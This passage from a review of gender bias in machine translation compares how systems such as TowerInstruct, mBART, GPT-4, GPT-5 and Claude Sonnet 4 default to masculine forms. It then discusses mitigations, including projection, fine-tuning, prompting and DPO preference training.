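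*ConGA*, by Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), reports a similar default in more natural text. A linguist labelled each mention of a person in English sentences from TED talks as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Of the 1,559 mentions, 909 were ambiguous, for example because the speaker said only "I" or "you". The linguist then marked the gender of the corresponding words in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

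| English | Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine | Masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine | Feminine | 0 | 2 |

When the English left gender ambiguous but the Italian translation marked it, TowerInstruct used the masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. A masculine form for "I" may be right if the speaker is a man, but the models translated single sentences with no information about the speaker's gender.

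Both models did much better when the English specified the gender. TowerInstruct was right in 93% of the feminine cases and mBART in 78%. On WinoMT, TowerInstruct was right for only 52% of women, so the pronoun puzzles in that test are probably harder than most sentences in a talk. The models could still mix genders within a sentence. In one about women who had to leave their jobs after marrying, both used the feminine "sposate" (married) but then referred to the same women with the masculine pronoun "li" (them).

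These counts come from a single annotator. They also leave out nearly 490 English mentions per model that had no match in the Italian annotations, often because Italian drops subject pronouns.

### From genderless languages into English

Translation from Turkish or Finnish into English raises the opposite problem, because the system has to choose between "he" and "she" or avoid the choice. Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50 for this task and also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Their results differed clearly depending on whether the context indicated gender.

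In sentences where the context determines the pronoun, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time, compared with 55% for Google Translate and 40% for the original mBART-50. It still made some clear errors. One Indonesian sentence describes an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, one of whom often prepares meals in zero gravity. GPT-4 translated that person's pronoun as "she", presumably because of the cooking.

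When the sentence did not determine the gender but a stereotype could influence it, GPT-4 wrote "he" in 60% of cases and "she" in 22%. In sentences about leadership, the figures were 77% and 18%. Even for traits that people associate with women, it wrote "he" more often, by 53% to 35%. A model that infers gender well from context can therefore still default strongly to "he".

Fine-tuning largely removed this default in mBART-50, which then used a gender-neutral pronoun in 93% of the stereotype sentences. The training data did not need to cover every language. A version fine-tuned only on Indonesian reached 78.3% accuracy on the whole test, which includes five other languages, compared with 87.6% for the version trained on several languages. Much of what the model learned was to write "one" in English, which carries over easily between source languages. The method may carry over less well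 to translation into German, because choosing "Ärztin" over "Arzt" requires vocabulary specific to the target language.

### GPT-5, Claude and other commercial models

The Basque benchmarks of Murillo and colleagues include the newer models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In Basque, even the pronouns are gender-neutral. The researchers had GPT-4o translate WinoMT into Basque, corrected the result by hand and adapted it to local culture, which left 1,827 different sentences. Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and most of the systems also translated them into French. All the systems favoured masculine forms.

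Since the Basque sentences do not specify anyone's gender, no single translation is correct. Murillo and colleagues instead compared the share of women in each translated occupation with the share in the Basque Country's employment statistics. These are some of the correlations:

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
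| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 came closest to the workforce statistics in Spanish, but it is debatable whether that is good. A system that translates nurses as women and engineers as men may match the workforce well, but it does so by guessing gender from the occupation. The correlation can also be high even if the system uses too many masculine forms overall.

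Another score, GRAPE, measures that surplus for each occupation:

masculine share in translations / men's share of the jobs − 1

A score of zero means that the share of masculine translations equals the share of men in the job, and a score of 1 means that it is twice as large. The highest Spanish score, averaged over all systems, was 23.4 for housekeepers. Only 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are men, so this score implies that roughly 85% of the translations were masculine. Tailors have a lower score of 12.4, but 7.3% of them are men, which implies that about 98% of the translations were masculine. Because the score depends heavily on how rare men are in a job, a higher score does not necessarily mean that a system used more masculine forms.

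Translation quality hardly depended on gender in the other direction, from Spanish and English into Basque. The researchers measured it with chrF++, which scores a translation's overlap in characters and words with a reference translation from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores for sentences about women and men differed by less than 0.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.1 points higher on English sentences about women, a small but statistically significant difference.

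These results don't show whether GPT-5 uses pronouns to choose the correct gender, because the Basque sentences have no gendered pronouns. The two English–Italian studies give only individual examples of how ChatGPT handles them. In March 2025, it translated a housekeeper whom the sentence calls "he" as the feminine "la governante". In September 2025, it made the same mistake and also translated a female farmer as the masculine "il contadino".

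Large language models do better in other examples. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 test in which four systems translated an Italian sentence into German. In the sentence, a man recalls wanting to be a sexy dancer. DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman, while ChatGPT and Gemini Advanced got the gender right. Hand-picked examples like this show that an error can occur, but they don't measure how often it does.

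Companies publish little that would help answer these questions. *Beyond the Marketing*, a trade-press article in MultiLingual, covers OpenAI's GPT-Translate and Google's translation service, which Google has rebuilt around Gemini 3 Pro. It complains that claims such as "state-of-the-art" rarely come with public evaluation data. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so their scores don't support conclusions about the strongest models of late 2026, and scores for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 support them even less.

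### Projection and fine-tuning

Projection needs access to a model's internal vectors, so outsiders can use it on Llama 2 but not on GPT-5. Limisiewicz and colleagues showed with ALMA-R that the method carries over when that access is available.

Simai and colleagues switched gender in Llama-2-7B instead of deleting it, by converting the vector just before the output layer from one gender to the other. Words of the new gender then became more likely than those of the old one in 99.2% of cases. A newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%. Accuracy for professions also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

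Three simpler methods, such as adding a fixed vector, switched the preferred gender in 81–93% of cases but made the original gender easier to recover, with 89–99% accuracy. This is probably because they swap the positions of women's and men's vectors but keep the two groups separate. The experiment tested next-word prediction, not translation. In translation, switching the gender would help only if another source, such as the user, supplied the correct one.

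Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a provider that offers it as a service. TowerInstruct shows that further training can greatly improve a language model's handling of gender, even when the training does not target gender. Training on a small set of handwritten or generated examples might do more, and adapters would reduce the computation needed. Specialised fine-tuning can also damage the model's ability to follow instructions, which matters more for a language model than for a system that only translates.

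For models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, lattice rescoring remains an option, provided the rescoring model handles gender better.

### Prompting

Prompting needs neither a gender direction nor a training corpus. *The power of Prompts* (2024) tested it on translation from English. The best prompt combined a few invented example sentences, structured like WinoMT's, with the instruction "Proceed step by step". It raised a language model's WinoMT accuracy by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish, which put the model on a par with dedicated translation systems. TowerInstruct's gain over TowerBase in Italian was similar, at 11.2 points, but the models and languages differ.

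Because the examples imitate the test, the result may overstate the benefit for ordinary text, as happened with the 388 handwritten sentences. The same prompt also reduced bias on Gold BUG, another test of whom a pronoun refers to, but helped less on MuST-SHE, which covers other gender problems too.

Prompting requires extra computation for every translation, since the model has to process the examples each time and write out any intermediate steps. Murillo and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can noticeably change the translations.

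### Preference training

Preference training shows a model two responses to the same prompt and trains it to favour the better one. A common version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The setting β controls how closely the training ties the model to the original. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses this method with β = 0.1 to reduce gender bias in language models outside translation.

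Suppose the English is "The doctor said she was tired". The preferred translation has "die Ärztin", and the rejected one has "der Arzt" but is otherwise the same. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred translation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Since the two translations differ only in gender, nearly all of the training signal concerns gender, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning most of it comes from words unrelated to gender.

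Such pairs are easy to obtain where a system already makes mistakes, because its own wrong translation can serve as the rejected one. The set would still have to be balanced, because if every preferred translation were feminine, the model could reduce the loss by using feminine forms for everyone.

*ConGA* proposes using its annotated sentences for this purpose but does not train a model on them. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) applies DPO to translation with a 9-billion-parameter model and automatically generated preferences, so the procedure is practical. But it aims to improve translation in general and provides no evidence about gender.

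### Can a technical method solve the problem?

Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on gender bias in translation published since 2014 and concluded that no single technical fix exists. Their review starts from the historian Londa Schiebinger's 2014 account of a workshop where experts from Google and elsewhere said "We can fix that!" after listening to the problem for about 20 minutes.

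Of these papers, 51 propose a way to reduce bias. Some train or fine-tune on selected data, some edit embeddings, and others rewrite finished translations or prompt a language model. The review finds no method that is clearly best, partly because researchers tested the methods on different benchmarks and in few languages. English–German appears in 58 papers. Most studies translate isolated sentences, 105 treat gender as binary, and only 40 use human evaluation. This supports the view that nobody has found a general solution, but with such scattered tests, researchers could also have missed a method that works well across languages.

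The review also argues that people disagree about what an unbiased translation would be. This is convincing for "The doctor had been busy", where some users would want a neutral form, others both versions, and others the form that matches their own gender. It is less convincing for "The doctor said she was tired", where the masculine "der Arzt" is wrong. A method that prevents this error solves a technical problem, even if it leaves the social causes of the stereotype untouched.

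Language models could make both kinds of case easier. The NLLB model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts up to two million, so when Gemini translates the last page of a document, its input can still include the first page, where a woman was introduced. Sentence-level tests such as WinoMT cannot measure this advantage.

Google Translate and DeepL already offer a masculine and a feminine translation of simple sentences whose gender remains ambiguous. But a realistic sentence about several people can have more than ten gendered translations, and none of them covers people who are neither women nor men. With brief instructions and a few examples, some language models can produce gender-neutral Italian instead, though Savoldi and colleagues report that this ability varies widely between models.
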